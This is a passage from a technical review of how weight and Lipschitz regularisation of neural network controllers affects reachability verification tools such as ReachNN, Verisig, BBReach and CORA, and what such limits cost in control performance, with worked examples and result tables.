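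Speed also matters, because a faster method of computing enclosures allows more training steps in the same time. In Shen and Chou's tests on an untrained model of a plant, applying CROWN to all the time steps together gave slightly tighter sets than DiffReach but took about 100 times as long. A tool based on plain intervals was slightly faster than DiffReach on the quadrotor equations, but up to 95% of its enclosures became infinite within ten steps, and gradient descent cannot use an infinite enclosure.

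## How the benefit depends on the verification tool

A network that is easy to verify with one tool can be hard to verify with another, because each tool encloses the controller differently. In 2019, Fan and colleagues compared three tools on the small oscillator. When they lowered the network's Lipschitz bound, ReachNN went from failing to succeeding, while Verisig still failed, but later. Sherlock succeeded with every network they gave it.

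### Three tools and nine networks

All nine networks imitated the same optimal controller. Each tool had its own three networks, because Verisig cannot handle ReLUs and Sherlock handles only ReLUs. The three for ReachNN mixed ReLU and tanh. The property to verify was that the closed-loop system would be inside the target at step 30.

| Tool | Lipschitz bound | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
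| ReachNN | 9.34 | verified at step 30 | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN | 100 | unknown at step 30 | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN | 390 | unknown at step 5 | 13 h |
| Verisig | 11.3 | unknown at step 22 | 11.5 s |
| Verisig | 100 | unknown at step 14 | 11.2 s |
| Verisig | 400 | unknown at step 5 | 3.0 s |
| Sherlock | 8.3 | verified at step 30 | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | 50.0 | verified at step 30 | 6.0 s |
| Sherlock | 93.6 | verified at step 30 | 6.0 s |

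With a larger Lipschitz bound, ReachNN needs more samples, produces a looser enclosure, or both. With a bound of 100, the tool completed all 30 steps but could not prove that the loop reaches the target. With a bound of 390, it ran out of time. Each step then took about 2.6 hours, roughly 260 times the 35 seconds for the network with the lowest bound. A fixed precision would have required about 1,700 times as many samples, so the tool probably used looser error bounds as well.

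Verisig's differential equations for tanh neurons rely on the fact that tanh(z) is the value at time 1 of the solution of

y′ = z(1 − y²), y(0) = 0.

Verisig encloses the solutions in Taylor models. If z ranges over an interval, the solutions spread out, and a polynomial of fixed degree approximates them less accurately as the interval widens. Larger incoming weights widen the interval and so increase the error, even though Verisig never uses the Lipschitz bound. Fan and colleagues call the effect of the Lipschitz constant on Verisig "indirect yet significant". Even a bound of 11.3 was too high for Verisig to complete a proof, although ReachNN and Sherlock succeeded with bounds close to that.

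Sherlock fits a polynomial to the network and then solves a mixed-integer program to find the largest gap between them on the current set, so it doesn't need to add an error term for the network's behaviour between samples. For example, suppose a network computes u = 100x₁ on a square 0.2 wide. A linear polynomial matches it exactly, so Sherlock's remainder is zero. ReachNN, with 100 sampling cells along each side, still adds an error of 0.28.

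Sherlock's remainder can still depend on the weights, because polynomials fit sharp bends badly. On the interval [−0.1, 0.1], the best straight line differs from ReLU(x) by up to 0.025 and from 10·ReLU(x) by up to 0.25. A penalty that makes the controller less steep without making its bends less sharp would help Sherlock little. A penalty on unstable ReLUs should help more, because the mixed-integer program would then need fewer 0–1 variables.

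### Over-approximation error or different behaviour

A controller with a larger Lipschitz constant may spread its trajectories further apart, in which case even a perfect verifier would return larger sets. Sherlock's results suggest that this was not the main cause here. Its enclosures grew little as the bound rose from 8.3 to 93.6, so the true reachable sets of all three controllers fit within enclosures of similar size. Fan and colleagues conclude that the blow-up in the other two tools comes primarily from how the tools construct the over-approximation. Their published sentence also attributes it to the change in the controller, which contradicts this conclusion, probably because a "not" is missing.

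The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Sherlock analysed different networks from the other tools, and none of its networks had a bound near 400, where ReachNN and Verisig both failed by step 5. The fairest comparison is at bounds around 100, where Sherlock succeeded, ReachNN completed the analysis without a proof and Verisig stopped at step 14. But the ReLU network with a bound of 93.6 may have been much less sensitive than its bound implies. ReachNN can handle Sherlock's three networks, and running it on them would have separated the effect of the tool from that of the network.

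Exact methods have no approximation error, so training can only affect how long they take. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) uses hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets for ReLU controllers with linear plants. Only unstable ReLUs need a binary factor, and these factors make later calculations harder.

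Their method can also give up some accuracy for speed. One setting, γ, replaces an unstable ReLU's bent graph with the triangle around it if the shorter side of the input range, measured from zero, is at most γ times the longer side. With γ = 0.1, the range [−0.1, 1.9] gets a triangle and [−1, 1] stays exact. Shrinking a neuron's weights and bias together doesn't change whether it is unstable or whether it qualifies for a triangle, but shifting the bias can. A second setting merges neurons whose outputs stay within a common interval of limited size. Smaller incoming weights do help here, because they make more neurons eligible for merging.

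### Large initial weights in Verisig 2.0

Verisig 2.0, a later version with improved Taylor models, is still sensitive to a network's weights. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* by drawing the initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, which gave larger weights than in their main experiments. With one exception, the enclosures then contained large errors. The tool could not complete the analysis for TORA, a benchmark that models a cart with a rotating mass.

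These weights are not extreme. A random 100 × 100 matrix with this distribution has a spectral norm of about 2, and the absolute values in a typical row sum to about 8. In their main experiments, Tian and colleagues used smaller initial weights to avoid disadvantaging Verisig 2.0. With these smaller weights, Verisig 2.0 and the tool POLAR produced enclosures almost indistinguishable from the range of simulated trajectories on four of the seven tasks.

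Even without a penalty, a routine training setting can make a large difference to verification, so an experiment on weight penalties has to start the penalised and unpenalised networks from the same initial weights. Tian and colleagues judged the effect from plots and did not report the weights or Lipschitz bounds after training. Their test therefore shows that Verisig 2.0 is sensitive to weights but does not measure the size of the effect.

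### BBReach and one action per cell

Tian and colleagues also built a verifier, BBReach, for which the size of the weights doesn't matter. They were motivated by an analysis of the system

x₁′ = x₂ − x₁³, x₂′ = u

with POLAR. At the third control step, POLAR's remainder for the network was ±0.98, and at the fourth it was ±4.47. The remainders for the plant were only ±0.17 and ±0.46. Most of the error therefore came from approximating the network.

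Like ReachECO, BBReach avoids this approximation by requiring a controller that returns one fixed action in each cell of a grid. To ensure this, Tian and colleagues add a layer at the front of the network that replaces each state variable with the lower and upper edges of its cell. With cells 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) and every other state in its cell become (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), so the rest of the network returns the same action for all of them. The added layer stays fixed during training, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train the other layers.

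One pass of the reachability analysis has four steps:

1. Cut the boxes that make up the current enclosure along the grid lines.
2. Query the network at any one state in each piece to get the action for the whole piece.
3. Enclose the plant's solutions for that piece and action in a Taylor model, and put a box around the states at the end of the control step.
4. Merge boxes that are close together and nearly aligned.

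For example, a grid with spacing 0.1 cuts the box [0.15, 0.25] × [0.15, 0.3] into four pieces. One piece is [0.15, 0.2] × [0.2, 0.3]. If the network returns 0.5 on this piece, the states after 0.1 seconds lie in [0.172, 0.232] × [0.25, 0.35].

Without merging, the number of boxes grew rapidly in the experiments. Merging keeps the number small but adds some error. In an example from Tian and colleagues, the boxes [0.08, 0.16] × [0.3, 0.4] and [0.17, 0.25] × [0.32, 0.42] merge into [0.08, 0.25] × [0.3, 0.42], which has 28% more area than the two together.

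If this controller's output jumps at the edges of cells, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and ReachNN's error formula would not apply to it. BBReach can still verify it in seconds. The weights affect BBReach's analysis only through the controller's answers to its queries, but they can still make verification harder by changing the controller's behaviour. If neighbouring cells have very different actions, their boxes move apart and BBReach may be unable to merge them.

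The tests covered seven tasks, each with two to six state variables and four networks. BBReach verified all 28 networks, and POLAR verified 24. Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 tanh networks and could not handle the ReLU networks. ReachNN\*, an improved version of ReachNN, verified 13 of the 28. The table gives single-core times for some of the tanh networks. The oscillator task has the same initial and target sets as before, plus a region to avoid.

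| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | BBReach | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small oscillator | 2 | 2 of 20 | 46 s | 45 s | 17 s |
| Small oscillator | 2 | 3 of 100 | 43 s | 413 s | 125 s |
| TORA | 4 | 3 of 20 | 133 s | 69 s | 45 s |
| TORA | 4 | 4 of 100 | 112 s | not completed | not completed |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 of 20 | 15 s | 113 s | 84 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 4 of 100 | 15 s | 2,617 s | 677 s |

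BBReach takes about as long for a large network as for a small one, because it evaluates the network only at single points and spends almost all its time on the plant. With 20 cores, it finished every case in under 10 seconds. On the larger TORA network, Verisig 2.0's bound on the control input reached 10⁷ before the analysis stopped.

BBReach's networks had training rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks and took at most eight seconds longer to train. But the tools being compared did not analyse the same controllers. BBReach's advantage comes from its training method and its analysis together, and it cannot verify an ordinary controller without retraining it. Requiring one action per cell also constrains training, so it is a form of regularisation. BBReach makes the size of the weights irrelevant only by restricting which functions the network can represent.

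### The number of cells

BBReach needs only the cells that the enclosure touches, but their number still rises steeply with the number of state variables, as it does with ReachNN's sampling grid. An enclosure five cells wide in every direction covers 25 cells with two state variables and 15,625 with six. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can grow exponentially in the worst case.

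Their benchmarks barely test this. In every task with more than two state variables, the initial set was no wider than one cell in any direction. For the small oscillator, the cells were 0.02 wide and the initial set was 0.1 wide, so the first pass had to analyse at least 25 pieces. This helps explain why POLAR was faster on the smaller networks for that task.

Larger cells would help, but one constant action is a poor control law for a large region. In a follow-up, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, let the action vary linearly within each cell:

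u = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.

The network takes the edges of the cell as input and outputs the coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ of a linear function. A verifier can use this function directly because a linear function is a Taylor model with no remainder. Large coefficients therefore add no error from approximating the controller. The number of cells started at one and increased until training reached a set reward.

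| Task | State variables | Cells with constant actions | Cells with linear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small oscillator | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| x₁′ = x₂ − x₁³, x₂′ = u | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 254 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 |

Even 412 cells is few for 12 state variables, since halving each variable's range would give 4,096. A single linear controller was enough for the oscillator and the quadrotor. If a tool fails to verify an ordinary network on one of these tasks, the cause may be how the weights represent the control law, rather than the task requiring a complicated law.

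The new tool, LinCon, took 1.6 seconds for the smaller TORA network, while BBReach took 133 seconds on a workstation with the same specification. For the quadrotor, LinCon computed tight enclosures over 15 control steps in 1,054 seconds. POLAR and Verisig 2.0 analysed ordinary networks for the same task and completed only two steps in two hours. Tian and colleagues note in the LinCon paper that verification results can vary greatly between networks that differ only in their weights, and that this effect is hard to quantify.

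### The tools of 2026

ReachNN, Verisig and Sherlock did not take part in the 2026 competition, for which Sasaki and colleagues report results on 12 benchmarks. The four participating tools all try to preserve dependencies between the state and the control input:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes and can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons.
- CROWN-Reach inserts the linear bounds from CROWN into Taylor models of the plant. It also splits the initial set and processes the parts in parallel.
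- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax combines CROWN with intervals or polytopes. It treats the controller as acting continuously, instead of holding the input constant for each control step, so it analyses a slightly different system.

CORA verified 14 of its 23 benchmark problems, found counterexamples for seven and could not decide two. Its most impressive result was verifying a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons over 50 control steps in 33 seconds. The initial set was 0.8 wide in six of the variables. Sasaki and colleagues mention no regularisation in the controller's training. The controllers and computers differ from those in the LinCon experiments, but the contrast with two steps in two hours is too large for hardware alone to explain.

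Verification of smaller controllers has also become faster. CORA took 2.4 seconds to verify a TORA controller with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the older BBReach experiments, Verisig 2.0 took 69 seconds and POLAR took 45 seconds for a controller of the same size, with the same initial and target sets. The weights were again different, and the BBReach task also included an unsafe region.

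The size of the initial set and the controller can matter more than the number of state variables. One of the two problems CORA left undecided is a spacecraft docking task with only four state variables and a linear plant. Its initial positions cover a square 36 units wide, and its controller has two layers of 256 tanh neurons. Simulated trajectories appear stable, but the computed enclosure of the reachable states grows too large for CORA to decide the problem. CORA verified a cart-pole problem, also with four state variables, only with the initial set reduced to 40% of its width in each direction, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

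### Whether regularised networks still gain

Better tools have reduced the need for regularisation on standard benchmarks, since they can verify many ordinary controllers in seconds. But regularisation can still save a great deal of time. The competition includes a navigation task, designed to compare training methods, in which a robot has to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and finish in a goal region. The task has two controllers, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

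CORA verified the standard controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds, a 181-fold speedup. It could verify the standard controller only by repeatedly splitting the problem. The speedup was similar in the earlier test of set-based training on a vehicle, and here too some of it may come from the two controllers behaving differently.

Splitting the input box can make up for large weights, but the number of boxes needed rises quickly with the number of state variables. Doubling the weights in the first layer doubles the width of its neurons' input ranges. Halving the input box in every direction restores the original widths, but produces 2ⁿ boxes for n state variables. With four variables, compensating for weights eight times as large takes 4,096 boxes, which a graphics processor that handles tens of thousands at once could manage. With 12 variables, compensating for doubled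 weights already takes 4,096 boxes, and for quadrupled weights nearly 17 million. These counts are pessimistic, because a verifier doesn't have to split every box in every direction.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues, who develop α,β-CROWN, also covers ways to train controllers together with certificates that are easy to verify.

A better approximation of the activation functions can also make a verifier less sensitive to the size of the weights. Xie and Alanwar show that a Taylor polynomial approximates a smooth activation function well only over a limited range of inputs. The Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for inputs between −π/2 and π/2, because tanh becomes infinite at the complex numbers ±iπ/2. If a neuron computes tanh(wx), the limit on x is π/(2w), which is 1.57 for w = 1 and 0.39 for w = 4. Raising the polynomial's degree cannot extend this limit, and it increases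 the error beyond it.

Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over a whole interval instead of around one point, have no such limit. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 has an error of 3.46, although the sigmoid only ranges from 0 to 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree has an error of 0.00044.

The difference between Taylor and Chebyshev bounds matters only when the neurons' input ranges are wide. Xie and Alanwar measured it on random layers of 16 tanh neurons. With input ranges of ±0.5, the Taylor bounds were 2% wider than the Chebyshev bounds. They were 3.1 times as wide with ranges of ±2 and 46 times as wide with ±6. Small weights therefore reduce the difference between these methods, as small initial weights did for Verisig 2.0, POLAR and BBReach on four tasks.

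In closed loop, the gain from Chebyshev polynomials was much smaller. The largest verified initial set was 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide for TORA controllers with sigmoid or tanh neurons, and 1.05 times as wide for a cruise controller with tanh neurons. The polynomials made no difference for a ReLU controller. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the set representation, which limits both methods. Fixing the verifier's most weight-sensitive approximation therefore leaves other sources of error, some of which training can still reduce.

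## What regularisation costs in control performance

Regularisation can reduce control performance because a controller with small weights reacts weakly, and some plants need a strong reaction. Part of this loss follows from simple mathematics and applies to every training method. The rest depends on the task and on how training limits the weights, so only experiments can measure it.

### The smallest gain that works

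In the plant x⁺ = ax + bu with |a| > 1, the state moves away from zero unless the controller acts. With u = −kx, the loop multiplies x by a − bk at each step. The state stops growing only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the size of the gain has to be at least

(|a| − 1)/|b|.

For the earlier example with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the minimum is 0.2.

This minimum also applies to nonlinear controllers. If a controller has a Lipschitz constant of L, two trajectories that start a distance d apart are at least (|a| − |b|L)·d apart after one step. When L is below the minimum, this factor is greater than 1, so all trajectories move apart. In the example with L = 0.1, every interval of starting states grows by at least 10% per step. The loop therefore does not settle, so no verifier can prove that it does. Reading the state more often does not lower the minimum. For a continuous plant x′ = λx +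 βu with positive λ and β, the minimum gain is λ/β whatever the length of the control step.

Wei and colleagues use a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m. When it tilts slightly from upright, gravity pulls it further over with a torque of 9.81 newton metres per radian, so the controller has to push back more strongly than that. A Lipschitz limit below 9.81 would make the task impossible. Wei and colleagues' limit of 38 is about four times this minimum.

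Disturbances raise the minimum. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = ax + bu + w, where w can be anything between −W and W, and no trajectory can leave an interval of half-width r. One step takes the two ends of this interval to points at least (|a| − |b|L)·2r apart, and the disturbance adds W on each side. The result has to fit inside the interval, so

r ≥ W/(1 − |a| + |b|L),

as long as |b|L is between |a| − 1 and |a|. In the example with W = 0.1, the loop can settle into an interval of half-width 1 at best if L = 0.3, 0.5 if L = 0.4, and 0.2 if L = 0.7. At L = 1.2 the half-width is 0.1, which is the disturbance itself, and a higher limit brings no further improvement.

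The Lipschitz limit therefore has to be at least (|a| − 1 + W/R)/|b| to keep the state within a target of half-width R. A designer can calculate this minimum before training. If the limit is set below it, the property is false, and an "unknown" from the verifier is not due to over-approximation error.

### Copying a steep controller

A controller that is steep enough to stabilise the plant may still be too flat to copy its reference accurately. Suppose the reference rises with slope K over a length Δ, and the copy has a Lipschitz constant L smaller than K. The reference changes by KΔ and the copy by at most LΔ. The difference has to show up as errors at the two ends, so at one of them the error is at least

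(K − L)Δ/2.

With K = 10, L = 4 and Δ = 0.2, the reference rises by 2 and the copy by at most 0.8, so the largest error is at least 0.6. If the control input ranges from −1 to 1, an error of 0.6 is 30% of the range.

An average loss can be small despite such an error. Suppose this reference is constant at −1 before the steep part and at 1 after it. The copy, which has slope 4 and passes through the same midpoint, rises from −1 to 1 over a length of 0.5 instead of 0.2. If the training states are spread evenly over a length of 10, the copy's mean squared error is 0.006, well below the tolerance of 0.05 that Fan and colleagues used for steering.

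Regularisation degrades switching controllers most because their slope is infinite at the switch. If the reference jumps from −1 to 1, every continuous copy has an error of at least 1 right next to the jump, whatever its Lipschitz constant L. The constant only determines how wide the affected region is. A copy with L = 4 needs an input distance of at least 0.5 to go from −1 to 1, and one with L = 40 needs at least 0.05.

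A car heading straight for an obstacle can pass it on either side, so a good controller may steer hard left from one position and hard right from a position right next to it. A continuous controller has to steer straight somewhere in between. With L = 4, it steers at less than half strength across a band 0.25 wide, and a car in that band may turn too late. The slower turns of the distilled Dubins car are a milder case of the same problem.

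Constrained optimal controllers are also steep in places. Model predictive control (MPC) plans the next few inputs by solving an optimisation problem with limits on the states and inputs, applies the first input and then plans again. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, note that the MPC control law is piecewise linear for a linear plant and a quadratic cost. It may be constant where the input is at its limit and steep where the plan must avoid violating a constraint. A single Lipschitz limit must allow for the steepest piece, even if the loop rarely enters it.

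Schwan and colleagues also show how to decide whether a copying error is acceptable, by treating it as a disturbance of the control input. For a power converter, they designed an MPC controller that tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1, and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to copy it. They used a mixed-integer program to prove that the network's error never exceeds 0.073, so the network respects all the constraints and the loop converges to a small set around its target. Regularisation could increase the worst-case error by at most 0.027 before this proof failed.

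Combined with the bound above, a tolerated error E gives a minimum for the Lipschitz limit:

L ≥ K − 2E/Δ.

For K = 10, Δ = 0.2 and E = 0.1, L has to be at least 9, so regularisation can reduce the slope by at most 10%. The tolerance also reduces control performance, because a robust MPC controller has to keep a margin from its constraints.

Al Makdah and colleagues measured how limiting a controller's Lipschitz constant affects how well it copies an expert. The expert was a linear controller with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51 that made a vehicle follow a path. With a limit of 1, the copy matched the expert exactly, but with a limit of 0.1 it tracked the path poorly because its inputs could differ greatly from the expert's. The demonstrations started up to 2 units from the reference state. The fitting-error bound shows that at this distance the copy's error can reach at least 0.82, while the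 expert's largest input is 1.02.

Adding measurement errors of up to 0.5 made the expert track worse, while the copy with the limit of 0.1 tracked about as well as it had without them. The copy is robust in the sense that its performance hardly changed, but this does not mean it performed well. The same pattern appeared for a wheeled robot whose expert had a constant of 16.65, with limits of 50 and 0.5 for the copies.

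### Reward against the Lipschitz limit

In reinforcement learning there is no reference to copy, so the loss in performance appears as lower reward. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) varies the Lipschitz limit on controllers that swing a pendulum up and balance it. The best known strategy for this task switches sharply between pushing one way and the other, so the task should be a hard case for such a limit.

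The comparison used ten networks with sandwich layers for each limit, and ten ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters. The ordinary controller had a reward of −153, and one with a limit of 4 had −157, where zero would be perfect. Tightening the limit from 4 to 3 clearly harmed performance, so a designer who picks a limit without testing nearby values could easily miss where the loss begins.

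Barbara and colleagues also compared types of layer on the video game Pong, in which the controller sees only the screen. The table gives the average score difference, which can range from −21 to 21, and, in brackets, the steepest slope that a search found in the trained network. Ordinary networks scored 20.1, and the steepest slope found was 738.

| Lipschitz limit | Spectral normalisation | Orthogonal layers | Sandwich layers |
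|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 (1.1) | 13.6 (4.6) | 17.5 (4.2) |
| 10 | −19.4 (2.8) | 17.8 (9.0) | 19.5 (6.9) |
| 20 | −18.7 (6.1) | 20.0 (16.6) | 20.2 (12.4) |
| 60 | 1.2 (24.7) | 20.6 (34.8) | 20.6 (28.0) |
| 100 | 14.8 (42.4) | 20.4 (47.0) | 20.2 (42.5) |

Much of the loss in performance here comes from how the network enforces the limit. Spectral normalisation with a limit of 20 and sandwich layers with a limit of 10 produced networks with similar measured slopes, 6.1 and 6.9, but the spectrally normalised network lost almost every point while the sandwich-layer network won almost every point. A network can therefore have low sensitivity and still play well, but spectral normalisation did not produce one, probably because its bound is loose. The spectrally normalised network also trained very slowly, so longer training might close some of the gap.

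A later result is more favourable to spectral normalisation. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found that it performed about as well as a gradient penalty on a walking humanoid. This is consistent with the Pong result, because a loose bound does little harm to performance if the limit is generous enough for the task.

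In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate experts on four simulated systems. Their penalty acts only while the product of the layers' row-sum norms is above a chosen limit. They tested the networks with random noise and two kinds of attack on the measured state. The table compares the average rewards of networks trained without the penalty and with it. The last two columns show the worst of the three tests.

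| System | Limit | Plain, no noise | Limited, no noise | Plain, worst test | Limited, worst test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Two-legged walker | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| Pole on a cart | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

Without noise, the limit reduced the reward by 0.2% to 2.1%. In the worst test, it raised the reward by 11% to 63%. The results varied widely. For the walker, the standard deviation in the worst test was larger than the plain network's average. Lower limits than those in the table could also protect against noise, but they often reduced the noise-free reward more. Wu and colleagues attribute this reduction to the kind of copying error described above.

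The product of row-sum norms also caps how much interval analysis can widen a box in one pass, so the limited networks should be easier to verify, but the experiments measured only reward. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on how much noise can reduce reward, but it is very loose. If rewards are discounted by 1% per step and the other constants in the formula are 1, the bound allows a network with L = 5 and noise of 0.03 to lose up to 1,500 units of reward, even though the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100.

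Wei and colleagues measured control effort as well as speed. They started their pendulum at 200 points on the edge of the verified region and averaged the results.

| Controller | Control effort | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (LQR) | 354 | 11.4 s |
| Earlier neural controller | 303 | 8.5 s |
| Lipschitz-limited controller | 256 | 9.7 s |

The limited controller used the least effort and settled faster than the linear one, although the earlier neural controller was faster still. The controllers also differed in how they were trained, so the table does not show how much the limit alone reduces performance. It does show that a controller can perform well with a limit near the gain of a good linear controller.

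Other regularisers can also reduce performance. The sign penalty in *T4V* usually lowered classification accuracy, and set-based training could slow a drone down when measurement errors were small.

### Why a mild limit can improve performance

A steep controller can perform best in an ideal simulation but fail when its measurements arrive late. The table covers the earlier plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with a controller that acts on an old measurement. It lists the range of gains that stabilise the loop, the gain that brings the state to zero fastest and, in the last column, the factor by which the distance from zero eventually shrinks per step at that gain.

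| Delay | Stabilising gains | Fastest gain | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 to 2.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 step | 0.2 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 2 steps | 0.2 to 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.8 |

As the delay grows, the minimum stable gain stays at 0.2, but the maximum drops quickly. A gain of 1.2, which is perfect without a delay, makes the loop unstable when the measurement is one step old. With a delay of two steps, even 0.7 is too high, while 0.3 still works. A Lipschitz limit of 0.5 would slow the response in a simulation without delays, but it would prevent failure on a system with these delays.

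Barbara and colleagues' pendulum experiment fits this pattern. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, or two control steps, the ordinary controller could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but the one with a limit of 4 could. The ordinary controller reverses its full torque at a sharp boundary. If the measurement is late, the controller keeps pushing after the pendulum has crossed the boundary, then overcorrects. The smoother controller has already reduced its torque by the time the pendulum crosses.

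Measurement errors have a similar effect. With a limit of 4, an error of 0.11 can change the network's output by at most 0.44, whereas near a sharp boundary the same error can reverse the torque completely. Attacks of this size toppled the pendulum under the ordinary controller but caused only minor oscillations under the limited one.

Another reason is that real motors cannot change their torque instantly. Shin and colleagues explain that simulations often assume they can, so training can produce controllers that rely on changes too abrupt for any real motor. In *LipsNet*, Song, Duan and colleagues (2023) trace rapidly fluctuating actions to the high Lipschitz constants of controller networks, and point out that the fluctuations wear out mechanical parts. In *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used Lipschitz-constrained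 controllers on real humanoid robots, which walked over irregular ground and recovered from pushes.

A limit on L can also help a copy between its training examples. If every state is within a distance δ of a demonstration, moving from the demonstration to the state changes the expert's output by at most Kδ and the copy's by at most Lδ, so the copying error grows by at most (K + L)δ. An error bound by Al Makdah and colleagues is based on this idea. For K = 0.51 and δ = 0.5, lowering L from 1 to 0.51 reduces the bound on the extra error from 0.76 to 0.51, and the copy can still match the expert at every demonstration. Reducing L any further increases the fitting error.

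### Different limits for different parts

A single limit on how strongly the controller reacts must be loose enough for the part of the task that needs the strongest reaction. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) makes this point about regions of the state space, and says that a single global constant can rule out the optimal controller.

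The same problem arises between a robot's joints. A humanoid's legs have to react quickly to uneven ground, while its arms should stay still. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the acceleration of the leg joints to 600 radians per second squared and that of the arm joints to 20.

In simulation on flat ground, the arm commands changed at a rate of 4.57 with a standard controller, 1.76 with a global Lipschitz penalty, and 0.65 with separate limits. Smoothness also benefited the lower body, whose energy use fell by 38% with the global penalty. These figures do not measure how well the robot followed its commanded speed.

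Limits on motion would not directly help a verifier, because they shape what the robot does in simulated runs but don't bound the network's weights or its slope between the states the robot visited. Lipschitz limits that vary by direction could both shape motion and help a verifier. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), such limits made a humanoid more stable and better at withstanding impacts, with less oscillation and lower energy use.

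### A fair comparison

A fair test of a regulariser changes only its strength, starting from zero, and keeps the architecture, training data and initial weights the same. Each setting needs several random seeds, and failed training runs should be counted because the successful runs alone would not show that a penalty makes training unreliable. Tuning also matters. Barbara and colleagues tuned their pendulum training for ordinary networks and reused those settings for the limited ones, so their results, if anything, understate how well the limited networks can perform.

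Comparing controllers at equal performance requires training them at many regularisation strengths, recording each one's reward and share of properties verified, and comparing the verified shares at the same reward. Neither number is enough on its own. In the earlier example, if the property requires the interval to be less than 1 wide after five steps, plain interval analysis verifies only the weak controller (k = 0.3), although its true interval is about 20 times as wide as the strong controller's (k = 0.7).

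One can separate over-approximation error from changed behaviour by dividing the width of the enclosure by the width of a box around many simulated trajectories. The simulated box may miss reachable states, so this ratio tends to overstate the error. Widths are easier to interpret than volumes, because with 12 state variables an enclosure that is 10% too wide in every direction has 3.1 times the volume. The excess width is also worth reporting, since a smaller true set can raise the ratio even if the excess doesn't grow. An enclosure 0.2 wide around a true set 0.1 wide has a ratio of 2 and an excess of 0.1, while one 0.11 wide around a true set 0.03 wide has a ratio of 3.7 but an excess of 0.08.

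The table applies these criteria to some of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Same architecture | Networks per setting | Control performance | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pendulum, Huang and colleagues | no | 1 | similar in simulation | enclosures |
| Dubins car, Fan and colleagues | yes | 1 | slower turns | proofs and enclosures |
| Volume penalty, Chaudhury and colleagues | yes | 1 | almost the same trajectories | enclosures |
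| Set-based training, Wendl and colleagues | yes | 5 | sometimes slower | certified reward |
| Pendulum swing-up, Barbara and colleagues | similar size | 10 | reward | none |
| Imitation, Wu and colleagues | yes | 4 | reward | none |

The experiments with the best data on reward did not include verification, and most of those that did trained only one network per setting. Wendl and colleagues used several seeds and ran verification, but their certified reward combines the quality of control with the tightness of the enclosure. Shen and Chou come closest to fully measuring the trade-off, since they reported both the tracking error and a comparison with simulated sets.

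The pendulum would be a practical system for filling the gap on Lipschitz limits, because it has only two state variables and Barbara and colleagues have already found where the reward begins to fall. Running a current reachability tool on ten controllers for each limit would show how much of the gain in verification can be achieved before the reward drops.
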